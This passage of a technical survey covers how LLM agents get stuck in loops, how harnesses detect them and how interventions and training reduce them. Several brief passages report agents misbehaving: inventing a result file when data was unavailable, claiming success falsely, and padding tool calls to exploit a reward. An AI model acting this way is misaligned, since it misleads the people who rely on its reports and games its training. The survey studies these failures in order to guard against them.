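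Crush's detector misses the loop because the failed call appears in only five of the last ten steps. It would fire at step 11 if the agent repeated the call. A higher threshold avoids false alarms but wastes a few steps, which may be acceptable when each step costs little.

All three would miss the loop if the agent tried a slightly different file name each time, or if it did ten steps of other work between attempts and opened other files along the way.

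### Fingerprints of web pages

In a browser, an agent can try many different clicks without changing anything, so its calls are a poor guide to whether it is stuck. A harness can instead check whether the page has changed. *Building a Browser Agent That Doesn't Get Stuck*, a 2026 blog post whose page credits the draft to the model Opus 4.5, describes a detector of this kind. After each action, it computes a hash $h_t$ of the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, links and text on the page. The hash and the page's address $u_t$ together form a fingerprint:

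$$f_t=(h_t,u_t)$$

If the fingerprint stays the same for several turns, the agent has stalled. This check detects both an agent that repeatedly clicks a disabled button and one that clicks five different buttons blocked by a pop-up window.

Oscillation shows up as two alternating fingerprints, for example when the agent keeps opening a menu and closing it again. The post's formula requires

$$h_t=h_{t-2}=h_{t-4} \quad\text{and}\quad h_{t-1}=h_{t-3}$$

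which takes five states, A, B, A, B, A, although its text describes a check of the last four. With four states, the alarm comes one step earlier but is more likely to catch an agent that has merely gone back once to check something.

Longer cycles, such as A, B, C, A, B, C, need a more general test. A harness can look for a period $p$ such that

$$f_i=f_{i-p}$$

for each of the last $p$ states. With $p=3$, this compares the last three states with the three before them. A harness might try every period from 1 to 10, which requires storing only the last 20 fingerprints. A period of 1 needs a longer run of identical states, since a single unchanged page is common.

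Fingerprints fail if the hash covers too much or too little. A clock or a rotating advertisement changes the hash on every visit, so an agent stuck on that page appears to be making progress. Leaving out elements that change by themselves helps prevent this. Scrolling through a long document may leave both the accessibility tree and the address unchanged, even though the agent is reading new text, so it helps to include the scroll position in the hash.

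The post reports that detecting oscillation raised its agent's success rate by 3 percentage points on a 50-task benchmark. That is one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The gain also depends on how the agent recovered from loops, so it does not measure how often the detector was right.

### Having a model judge progress

A semantic loop produces few exact matches, but a model that reads the history may detect that the agent has run the same search in four different wordings. The harness can run this check as a separate model call after every step or at intervals.

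Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, combines such a check with simple matching. In the code for its detector, Google (2025) describes a service that monitors repeated tool calls and repeated sentences. The service also keeps count of the turns since the user's prompt, the interval between model checks and the turn of the last check. A periodic check of this kind works roughly as follows:

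1. The harness counts the agent's turns.
2. When the interval has passed, it sends part of the history to a model and asks whether the agent is stuck.
3. If the answer is yes, the harness reports a loop. Otherwise, it waits for the next interval.

Gemini CLI lets users turn off loop detection for the session, which is useful mainly when the program mistakes normal work for a loop. Since version 0.6.0, released in September 2025, it has offered this choice in a dialog whenever it detects a loop, according to Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog* (2025).

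In *Magentic-One* (2024), a lead agent called the Orchestrator directs several specialised agents and checks for loops in every round. It keeps a task ledger with the facts, guesses and overall plan, and a progress ledger that it fills in each round by answering five questions. If the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. While the counter stays within a limit (at most 2 in the experiments), the Orchestrator chooses the next agent and instruction as usual. Once the counter exceeds the limit, the Orchestrator stops handing out steps and reconsiders the plan. The counter lets the agents recover from small errors and prevents one mistaken judgement from interrupting the work.

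The computation a judge adds depends on how often it runs and how much it reads. In the earlier example, an agent that repeated itself 100 times with a context of 10,000 tokens read about 3.5 million tokens. A judge that read the full history after every step would double that. If it read only the latest 10,000 tokens at every tenth step, it would add 100,000 tokens, or about 3%, but a loop could continue for nine steps before the next check. In *Magentic-One*, checking for progress adds little computation because the Orchestrator already has to assess each round to choose the next step.

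Model judges have performed poorly at a related task, recognising when an agent claims to have finished but has not (false success). *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared them with a small trained classifier on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the strongest judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of the false successes and the classifier found 72%. Flagging runs at random would have found about 10%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

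A loop may be easier to judge than a false claim of success, since the history contains the repeated steps. But a judge also has to decide whether the repetition was useful, and the agent's confident account of its progress could mislead the judge. *CURA* (2026), which develops alarms for agents that operate a desktop computer, found that 267 of 331 claims of completion were correct, and that claims became less reliable as runs got longer. Loops are also most likely in long runs.

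### Warnings from falling entropy

All the detectors so far need some repetition or lack of progress before they can fire. An earlier warning might come from the model's certainty about its next action, which researchers measure with entropy. If a model gives its possible actions the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the entropy of the choice is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely actions give an entropy of 2 bits, and two give 1 bit. If one action has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

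In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues tracked this measure in agents that work through a command line, estimating it from the probabilities of the tokens in each action. They found that entropy gradually fell below its normal level, starting tens to hundreds of turns before repetition began.

To turn this into a warning, the method uses a Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropies in a recent window with a baseline from behaviour without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts the pairs in which the recent one is lower, with ties counting half. If nothing has changed, the count should be about half the number of pairs.

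For example, comparing each of 5 entropy values in the recent window with each of 20 in the baseline gives 100 pairs. If entropy has not changed, the recent value should be lower in about 50 of them. A drop large enough to make it lower in 90 would occur by chance roughly 0.3% of the time. Because the test uses only the order of the values, a single extreme entropy cannot produce this result.

That calculation treats the values as independent, but consecutive actions in a run often resemble each other. A harness would also repeat the test after every step. If each of 100 independent tests had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of normal runs would trigger at least one. Overlapping windows make the real figure lower, but a threshold that works for a single test would still cause too many false alarms over a whole run.

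Low entropy also has harmless causes. For example, an agent renaming 50 files in the same way should be very certain of its next action. The harness also needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides, so this method is easiest to use with open-weight models.

### Cumulative sums

A long series of slightly unusual values can be strong evidence of a change, even if each value alone is weak evidence. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from normal until they cross a threshold. In their work on circular reasoning, Duan and colleagues use it to predict statement loops, in which a reasoning model repeats sentences.

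They first train a linear classifier to distinguish the model's internal activations during a loop from those during normal reasoning. For each new sentence $i$, the classifier gives a score $x_i$, which is higher when the activations look more like those in a loop. The method then updates a running sum:

$$S_i=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in responses without loops. The sum rises when a score is above $r$ and falls when it is below, but it never drops below zero, so a long normal stretch cannot cancel out later high scores. The method raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold $h$ for $p$ consecutive sentences.

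With $r=0.2$, $h=2$ and $p=2$, six invented scores give:

| Sentence | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The sum crosses the threshold at sentence 5, and the alarm comes at sentence 6. Four high scores in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, even though no single score is above 1.2.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning models with greedy decoding. For each model, they used 50 normal responses to set the threshold and tested on at least 50 responses with loops and 50 without. The method predicted 64% to 76% of the loops, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of the normal responses. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the text began to repeat. When the alarm was set to go off the first time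 the threshold was crossed, the method caught 72% to 86% of loops but wrongly flagged 40% to 62% of normal responses.

The method's false-positive rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most responses do not loop, although the researchers describe it as low. For Qwen3-8B, the method caught 64% of loops and flagged 30% of normal responses. If 100 of 1,000 responses loop, it would raise 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be right. At that rate, an alarm could still be useful for triggering a second check that takes little compute, but ending the run at each alarm would do a lot of damage.

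The classifier separated loops from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy on two models. That test included text that was already repeating, which is much easier to recognise than the text leading up to a loop.

The warning signs in reasoning text may not apply to agents. Shortly before a statement loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and the model is very uncertain how to continue at these points. In the terminal agents, actions became more predictable as a loop approached. One study measured individual tokens and the other measured actions, but a detector that triggers on low entropy could still miss a loop that begins with the model repeatedly reconsidering.

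### How often are detectors wrong?

The descriptions of the OpenHands, Crush, OpenRouter and OpenClaw detectors give rules and thresholds, but no error rates. Some developers doubt that detectors are necessary. According to comments in the *loop_guard.rs* file of Koda, a coding agent that copies Gemini CLI's approach, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. This claim is about other companies' products and may be out of date.

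Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported false alarms from its loop detector. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the agent was writing an internet address in binary. The detector treated a long run of zeros, which was a correct part of the address, as runaway text and cut off the answer. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, the agent kept trying to click a button that was off the edge of the page. The user thought its attempts to get around the problem were sensible, but the detector interrupted them. These reports don't establish how often false alarms happen.

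*CURA* is one of the few studies to compare a detector with human judgement of whole agent runs. Six of its 71 failed runs reached the step limit, and manual review classed four of these as loops. In three of the four, the agent returned to the same spreadsheet dialog about every 15 steps, trying menus, macros and scripts in between. Rules that require consecutive repeats would miss these loops, and so would a ten-step window like Crush's, which would hold at most one or two of the visits.

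One rule for detecting longer cycles flags a run if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps, and no more than 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The rule agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. With so few runs, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 50% to 95%.

A detector that counted repeated actions wrongly flagged agents that were formatting table cells one at a time, which is repetitive but productive. It also missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches, because no sequence of actions recurred. *CURA* therefore uses other signals, including the meaning of the agent's actions and how much the screen changes, rather than relying on repeat counts.

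Lazaridis and colleagues tested detectors of repeated text within a response by having reviewers label 81 outputs without seeing the detectors' results. The reviewers judged 44 outputs repetitive and 37 not. A detector called Antidoom wrongly flagged only one output but missed 18 of the 44. Twelve of the misses were lists that ended up repeating the same few items, and six were long passages that recurred far apart.

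The researchers' own detector caught more of the repetition but raised five false alarms. In four of them, the text contained answer-checking lines that were empty once the detector stripped out formatting, so it counted them as identical list items. The researchers deliberately sampled both outputs that the detectors had flagged and outputs that they had not, so these error rates would not apply to a model's ordinary output.

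## What gets a looping agent moving again?

Once a detector reports a loop, the harness has to change something, because a model given nearly the same context will probably repeat the same step. Which change helps depends on why the agent is looping.

| Intervention | Cause it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Message that names the repetition | The agent has overlooked its earlier attempts | The agent knows it is stuck but has no better idea |
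| Refusal of the duplicate call | None; it prevents the call's cost and side effects | The agent keeps proposing the call, or needs a fresh result |
| Written reflection | A wrong explanation of earlier failures | The same model writes the same wrong explanation |
| Higher temperature | A near-tie that greedy decoding always settles the same way | The random choice is no better |
| Rewritten history | Copies of the repeated step in the context | The new version omits what the agent has tried |
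| Return to an earlier state | A wrong turn on which later steps depend | The agent takes the same turn again |
| Stronger model | A step that the current model cannot work out | The information is missing, so no model can proceed |
| Question to the user | Missing information or permission | Nobody answers, or the agent asks too often |
| Ending the run | None; it limits the cost | The agent would have recovered |

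### Six controls on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues tested six run-time controls on Qwen3-8B, one at a time, using the 300 CodeGym tasks with summarised history. The duplicate blocker, the temperature and the repetition penalty were active throughout each run. The other three controls acted only when a detector flagged the agent as stuck.

| Control | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
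|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Remind when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |

The loop rate is a poor measure of controls that wait for a detector. A run counts as looping after one repeat, which has usually happened by the time the detector fires, so even ending the run at that point leaves it in the count. The other columns are fairer to these controls but also show little benefit. Reflection and reminders saved less than half a step per task, and neither raised the success rate. Each control was tested only once on 300 tasks, which gives the success rate a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so small differences could be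 due to chance.

### A message that names the repetition

Reminders worked much better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data. Its open model tended to repeat a tool call after the task was complete. When the harness detected the repetition, it sent a message telling the model to write its summary. The message stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two the run reached its cap on calls.

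The message probably worked so well because it named the only thing the model had left to do. On CodeGym, a reminder could point out the repetition but not the action that would solve the task.

Yang and colleagues built ToolPulse, a layer between a coding agent and its tools, and measured its effect on both the agent's behaviour and the outcome. In one run, after the agent had issued the same search three times, ToolPulse added a reminder to the result and the agent switched to running tests. The full experiment compared unassisted runs with four kinds of help: a short reminder, a reminder with guidance, a structured display of the evidence, and advice from a fast auxiliary model. It covered 90 bug-fixing tasks and three models in 1,350 runs.

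When an agent was correctly warned that a sequence of steps was unproductive, it made a substantive change in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the setting. Short reminders had the highest overall rate of substantive changes. Even so, the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help.

The 30-task pilot study shows the same gap between leaving a loop and fixing the bug. Yang and colleagues used a detector that looks for similar stretches of a run. With Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the same pattern came back after 63% of alarms without reminders and 35% with them, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 19 to 17. The sample is small, with fewer than 20 alarms in each condition. Still, it makes sense that leaving a loop gives an agent time to try something else without helping it find the bug.

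A reminder can also interrupt a sound recovery. In one pilot task, the test program pytest was missing. The unassisted agent installed it. The agent that received reminders tried to write alternative code first, and installed pytest only after more failures.

Harnesses therefore limit how often they interrupt. *AgentTether* (2026) appends its correction to the tool's result, so the model reads it just before choosing the next step, and then waits for a cooldown period before correcting again. The coding harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adds one reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. The reminder's wording depends on whether the calls keep failing or keep returning a result the agent already has.

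### Refusing the duplicate call

Chen and colleagues' blocker answers a duplicate call with the earlier result and a warning. Its loop rate in the table is 46.7% because refused calls count as loops, but only 5.7% of runs executed a looping action.

The researchers counted the agent's proposals to see whether the blocker changed its choices. With the blocker on, the agent proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. The average number of such proposals per task fell only from 5.3 to 4.8.

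The blocker therefore kept duplicate calls from running but barely changed the model's tendency to choose them. The model also had to generate every refused call in full, so the blocker saved no model computation. Runs used an average of 24,900 tokens with the blocker and 23,900 without it. A blocker is more useful when the call is expensive or risky, such as a paid search or an email to a customer.

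Because a blocker acts before a call runs, it can also stop a repeated call that would have returned a new result. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and runs the same test again. A strict blocker would return the old failure, and the agent might wrongly conclude that its fix had not worked. To avoid this, the harness could clear the blocker's record after every action that changes something, or exempt tests and status checks.

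### Written reflection

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has an agent write a note about why an attempt failed and use it in the next attempt. Chen and colleagues adapted it for use within a run by having the model criticise its own behaviour before acting when the detector fired. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 55.3% and the success rate from 25.1% to 24.3%, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

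The change in timing may explain part of this, because a new attempt begins without the looping steps in its history, whereas reflection in the middle of a run leaves them there. The same model that misjudged the situation also writes the critique, usually without new evidence. A critique such as "I should try a different approach" applies to any loop and doesn't identify which approach to try. Reflection is more likely to work when the history contains a clue the agent has missed, such as an error message that names the wrong file.

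### A higher temperature, all the time or only when needed

Duan and colleagues use falling entropy as an early warning for terminal agents, and propose raising the temperature when it occurs. They compared this with summarising the agent's history.

| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

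Adaptive temperature, which adds randomness mainly when a loop is likely, removed about 14% of the loops for the first model and 40% for the second. A constant temperature of 0.7 raised the loop rate on CodeGym, perhaps because it also added randomness to steps where the agent was already making a good choice.

Neither version indicates which action is right, so sampling helps mainly when the good options are nearly tied, as with the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues studied.

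Lee and Choi limit the randomness further, to the decision where the agent is stuck. Their harness looks for an alternative among several candidate actions only after the model confirms the loop. The confirmation prompt omits the rule's evidence so that it doesn't influence the model's judgement.

With a repetition penalty of 1.2, the agent looped in more CodeGym runs than it did without one, but it also solved slightly more tasks (29.0%). This doesn't support the worry that such penalties damage tool calls, at least at this setting and with this model, but it also gives no reason to use one against loops.

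### Can a summary cure a loop if summaries cause loops?

Summarising reduced loops in the terminal agents, by 8% for Klear-8B-SFT and 30% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Duan and colleagues report that summarising broke loops less effectively than adaptive temperature but preserved strong models' accuracy better. Yet on CodeGym, summarising nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate, from 29.0% to 57.3%.

The two results are compatible because the summaries were used for different purposes and removed different things. The CodeGym harness summarises whenever the history gets too long, even if the agent is making progress, and may delete the only record of a failed attempt. A summary written in response to a loop warning replaces a history that is already making the agent repeat itself. If that history contains the same call 30 times, removing 29 copies loses nothing and leaves the model less to imitate.

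The papers' different definitions of a loop may also contribute. A summary could end some of the long loops that Duan and colleagues study but still cause an occasional extra repeat, which is enough for Chen and colleagues to count a run as looping.

The best summary for a stuck agent would therefore remove the repeated steps but keep one line with the call and its result. For example, a harness could replace thirty failed installs with "`install("geofmt")` was tried 30 times; each attempt returned 'no package named geofmt'". In Chen and colleagues' deletion tests, a one-line record prevented repeats nearly as well as the original text. This explanation still needs a direct test, in which the same agent gets summaries triggered by length in some runs and by loop warnings in others.

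### Going back to an earlier state

Sometimes an agent is stuck because of the state of its environment. A coding agent, for example, may have made a bad edit early on and then tried ten repairs that all depend on it. Restoring the files to their state before the edit undoes the damage, and cutting the agent's history at the same point removes the misleading steps.

If the harness restores an earlier state exactly and the model uses greedy decoding, the agent will make the same bad edit again. The restored context must therefore include something new, such as a note that the edit failed. The harness must also restore the agent's history and environment together. If it restores only the files, the history will still include the later edits, and the agent may act as if they still exist. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

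Research on code generation offers indirect evidence for starting again. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, a second chance after its program failed a test. The model succeeded in 27.5% of cases when it used the error to revise its solution, compared with 45.3% when it wrote a fresh solution from a new plan, which cost only slightly more. These were single failures on programming problems, not loops, but an agent that has already tried several repairs may gain even more from a fresh plan.

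### Handing over to a stronger model

Using a stronger model can help if the agent is looping because it cannot work out the next step. *CodeRescue* compares this option, called escalation, with the two cheaper ones on 360 failures, using GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

| Recovery | Failures solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revise using the error | 27.5% | $0.0012 |
| Start again with a new plan | 45.3% | $0.0016 |
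| Escalate | 68.6% | $0.0072 |
| Trained router chooses | 81.7% | $0.0055 |

The router, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, reads the problem and the error and chooses one of the three actions. It solved more failures than escalation alone because the cheaper model could solve some that the stronger model did not. In a larger sample of 720 failures, 28% were solved only by the cheaper model's second attempts, 45% only by escalation, and 27% by both.

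These shares add up to 100% because He and colleagues kept only failures that at least one action could solve. In the full collection, about half of the problems failed at first, and about 30% of all problems stayed unsolved whichever recovery action was used. Roughly three in five failures therefore could not be solved by any of the three actions, and escalating every failure would have solved only about 27% of all failures. When an agent loops, it is not known in advance whether any of the actions can solve its task.

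To control spending, the router gives each action $a$ a score $s(a)$ for how suitable it seems, subtracts a penalty for its cost $c(a)$, and picks the action with the highest value of

$$s(a)-\lambda c(a)$$

Suppose the router scores escalation at 0.6 and a new plan at 0.3, and they cost 7.2 and 1.6 thousandths of a dollar. With $\lambda=0$, it escalates. With $\lambda=0.1$, the cost penalty lowers the scores to −0.12 for escalation and 0.14 for the new plan, so the router chooses the new plan and stays with the cheap model. He and colleagues set $\lambda$ on a separate set of failures to keep the expected cost within a budget. At one such setting, the router solved 71.7% of failures for 35% of the cost of always escalating.

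General-purpose models without this training chose badly. The best of four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 45.3%, no more than a fixed rule of always restarting. A harness that simply prompts a model to choose a recovery method may therefore do no better than a fixed rule.

A stronger model that takes over can also continue the loop. When Pipis and colleagues had a teacher model continue its student's circular reasoning, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. The harness should probably give the new model the task, the current state and a short list of failed attempts instead of the full history.

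### When is it worth ending the run?

*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of stopping agents early. In the intrinsic method, the agent's prompt lets it end the run by writing "EXIT". In the extrinsic method, a separate call to the same model reads the history after every step and answers yes or no to whether the run should end. The tests used four open models and five sets of simulated household tasks, science experiments and games.

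The results for the extrinsic method varied widely. The value to the left of each arrow below is from before early exit, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, household | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 25 → 19 |
| Mistral-24B, household | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | 45 → 36 |
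| Llama-3.1-8B, grid world | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 | 66 → 41 |
| Mistral-24B, science | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 | 237 → 288 |

For Mistral-24B on household tasks, early exit cut the number of steps by a fifth with almost no loss in performance. In the grid world, Llama-3.1-8B stopped so early that it solved fewer than half as many tasks as it did without early exit. It used fewer steps per solved task, but that only helps someone who has thousands of interchangeable tasks and doesn't need any particular one done.

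Requiring both methods to agree was more cautious. With this requirement, Llama-3.1-70B solved 80.6% of household tasks in 17.0 steps, although the small gain in success may be due to the different prompt.

Lu and colleagues also used early exit to decide when to hand a task to a stronger model. Mistral-24B worked on household tasks until the check stopped it, and Llama-3.1-70B then continued with the rest of the 40 steps. They report an improvement of over 10% in the success rate. However, their case study lists seven tasks that were solved only with the handover and two that the weaker agent solved only when working alone, a net gain of five tasks out of 134, or about 4 percentage points. The stronger model completed around 15 tasks after taking over, but the weaker agent would have solved about eight of them anyway.

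Whether to stop depends on the chance of recovery. Let $p$ be the probability that a stuck agent will still solve its task, $V$ the value of the solution, and $C$ the expected cost of continuing. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$pV > C$$

Suppose 100 agents get stuck with 30 steps left each, and each step costs $0.02. If they continue, 20 will recover and finish after 10 more steps, and the other 80 will use all 30. The harness cannot identify the 20 in advance, but all of them will do something new within 5 steps.

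| Policy | Further steps | Cost | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | $0 | 0 | |
| Stop after 5 steps without anything new | 600 | $12 | 20 | $0.60 |
| Run to the limit | 2,600 | $52 | 20 | $2.60 |

If a solved task is worth $2, running to the limit costs more than the solved tasks are worth, but stopping at once loses 20 solutions that would have cost $0.60 each. A short grace period is better than either, though it works less well if agents recover late. If only 10 of those 20 runs do something new within 5 steps, the grace period costs $11 and solves 10 tasks, and solving the other 10 would cost another $41.

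The value of $p$ differs greatly between models. On CodeGym with summarised history, 15% of Qwen3-8B's looping runs still solved the task, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ending every Gemini run at its first repeat would have lost 54 of its 228 successes. Ending Qwen3-8B's runs when the detector fired saved 1.9 steps per task but lowered success by 3.4 percentage points. Steps per solved task stayed at about 60, so stopping early gained almost nothing.

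Many harnesses try a simple intervention before they end a run. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) sends the agent a guidance message when it breaks a loop, and the run ends after three consecutive failed attempts at error recovery.

### Asking the user

Some loops continue because the agent lacks something that only a person can provide, such as a password, a permission or a choice between two readings of the task. Changing the model or its history cannot supply this. Asking someone can, but the answer may take hours if the agent is working overnight. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, so a harness might send them only after a reminder has failed.

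*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent unable to finish its task report what it has done, explain why it stopped and suggest a remedy, such as "Please provide your API key to enable web search". The agent should also save its state. This makes a mistaken stop less disruptive, because the user can resume the run from where it ended. Where possible, the report of completed work should come from the harness's record of tool calls, because agents have sometimes invented a result file when they could not get the data they needed.

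## Can training stop agents from looping?

Reminders and blockers don't change the model, and Qwen3-8B kept proposing repeated calls even when a blocker stopped them from running. Training changes which actions the model is likely to take. It can remove most loops, but it can also cause them, depending on the training data and which behavior is rewarded.

### How training can teach repetition

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in a set of example runs. Developers often keep only runs that solved the task, but a successful run can still contain loops. For example, Qwen3-8B's loop and failure rates on CodeGym with summarised history suggest that roughly two in five of its successful runs contained a loop. A model that imitates such runs learns the repeated calls along with the useful ones.

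Training a model to imitate successful runs may make it loop more or less, depending on how much repetition the examples contain. Chen and colleagues trained a model to avoid loops, then had it imitate successful CodeGym runs. Its loop rate rose from 6.5% to 29.7%, and another round of training against loops lowered it to 2.3%. But imitation lowered the loop rate of the original Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 42.7%.

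In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each run, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to a high reward. A badly designed reward can encourage loops. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version of the reward credited every necessary call and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to make 18.3 calls per question when about 3 were necessary. Half of the calls were to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were necessary, the model made almost exactly the right number.

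Some developers deliberately reward tool calls so that the agent interacts with its environment instead of guessing. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 1 point for success and −1 for failure, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a maximum bonus of 1. The cap is meant to discourage meaningless repeats, but an agent can still raise its score by adding unnecessary calls until it has made valid calls in ten turns. A successful run with two such turns scores 1.2 points, while one with ten scores 2.

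### The Echo Trap

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's reasoning repetitive. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and a simulated online shop. The models had 3 billion parameters in the shop and 500 million in the other environments. Each run had at most five turns.

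One of their two training algorithms, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares the rewards within the group. If run $i$ earns $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and a positive advantage makes the choices in that run more probable. If four runs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

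In the gambling task and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the model reasoned about the gambling task's two options in varied ways, but later it used the same fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. They suggest that training reinforced whatever reasoning happened to precede a reward, until the model stopped trying anything else.

A drop in the spread of rewards within a group was often an early warning of collapse. On Frozen Lake with the PPO algorithm, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Erratic changes in entropy were also a warning sign. After sudden spikes in the size of the updates, the model usually did not recover.

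The main remedy is to train only on tasks where the rewards vary most between runs. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it throughout the experiment. Two other changes were to remove a term that holds the model close to its original version and to allow larger increases in the probability of successful choices.

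In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe template collapse, in which a model gives varied responses to one task but uses the same stock reasoning on every other task. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of this kind of failure. To detect it, they check which task in a batch would make the model most likely to write a given piece of reasoning. With 64 tasks, reasoning that ignores the task would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. One measure based on this idea had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. When every run of a task earns a similar reward, the update comes mostly from the parts of the training objective that are the same for all tasks. Dropping tasks whose runs earned similar rewards helped here too.

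In these experiments, the agents repeated the wording of their reasoning across different runs. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' actions looped more often within a run, though an agent that writes the same reasoning whatever it observes would plausibly repeat its tool calls as well.

### Turning a loop into a training example

DeLoop, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains a model on its own loops. It collects examples in four steps:

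1. The agent works on training tasks with summarised history.
2. A program applies the exact rule to each run and marks the looping actions.
3. For each looping action, the program finds the first later action in the same run that is not a loop and is a different call. If there is none, it discards the example.
4. It saves the history just before the looping action, with the looping action as the rejected response and the later action as the preferred one.

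In the server-grid run, the agent repeats its search from row 3, column 0 and gets the cell 3,0 again. Training uses this repeated search as the rejected response and offers a call the agent made later, which marks the server at 3,0 as visited, as the preferred response at the same point in the run. The call would have worked there because the agent already knew about the server and had not marked it.

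Moving a later action back could go wrong if that action depended on something the agent learned in between. The third step makes this unlikely, because everything between the two actions is either another loop or the same call with a new result.

The program never checks whether the preferred action is right. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% come from runs that failed. In one pair, the rejected action repeats a search for unvisited land, and the preferred action submits the answer 1. Skipping the check makes the pairs easy to collect. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), by contrast, takes each preferred action from an expert's run and the rejected one from the model's own attempts at the same step, which requires an expert run for every training task.

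### Direct preference optimization

DeLoop trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to favour one response over another. For a history $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

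Here $\pi_\theta$ is a response's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Each fraction is therefore the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how large a difference the training aims for.

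Suppose the original model repeats the search with probability 0.4 and marks the server with probability 0.2. Before training, both fractions are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training cuts the probability of the search to 0.04 and leaves marking at 0.2, the logarithms differ by 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value DeLoop uses, the loss falls only to 0.64, so training keeps widening the gap. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss would already have fallen to 0.10.

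The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and looping actions, so the model can reduce the loss by making the looping actions less probable without making the preferred ones more probable. During training, the average log-probability of the looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, and that of the preferred actions also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1.

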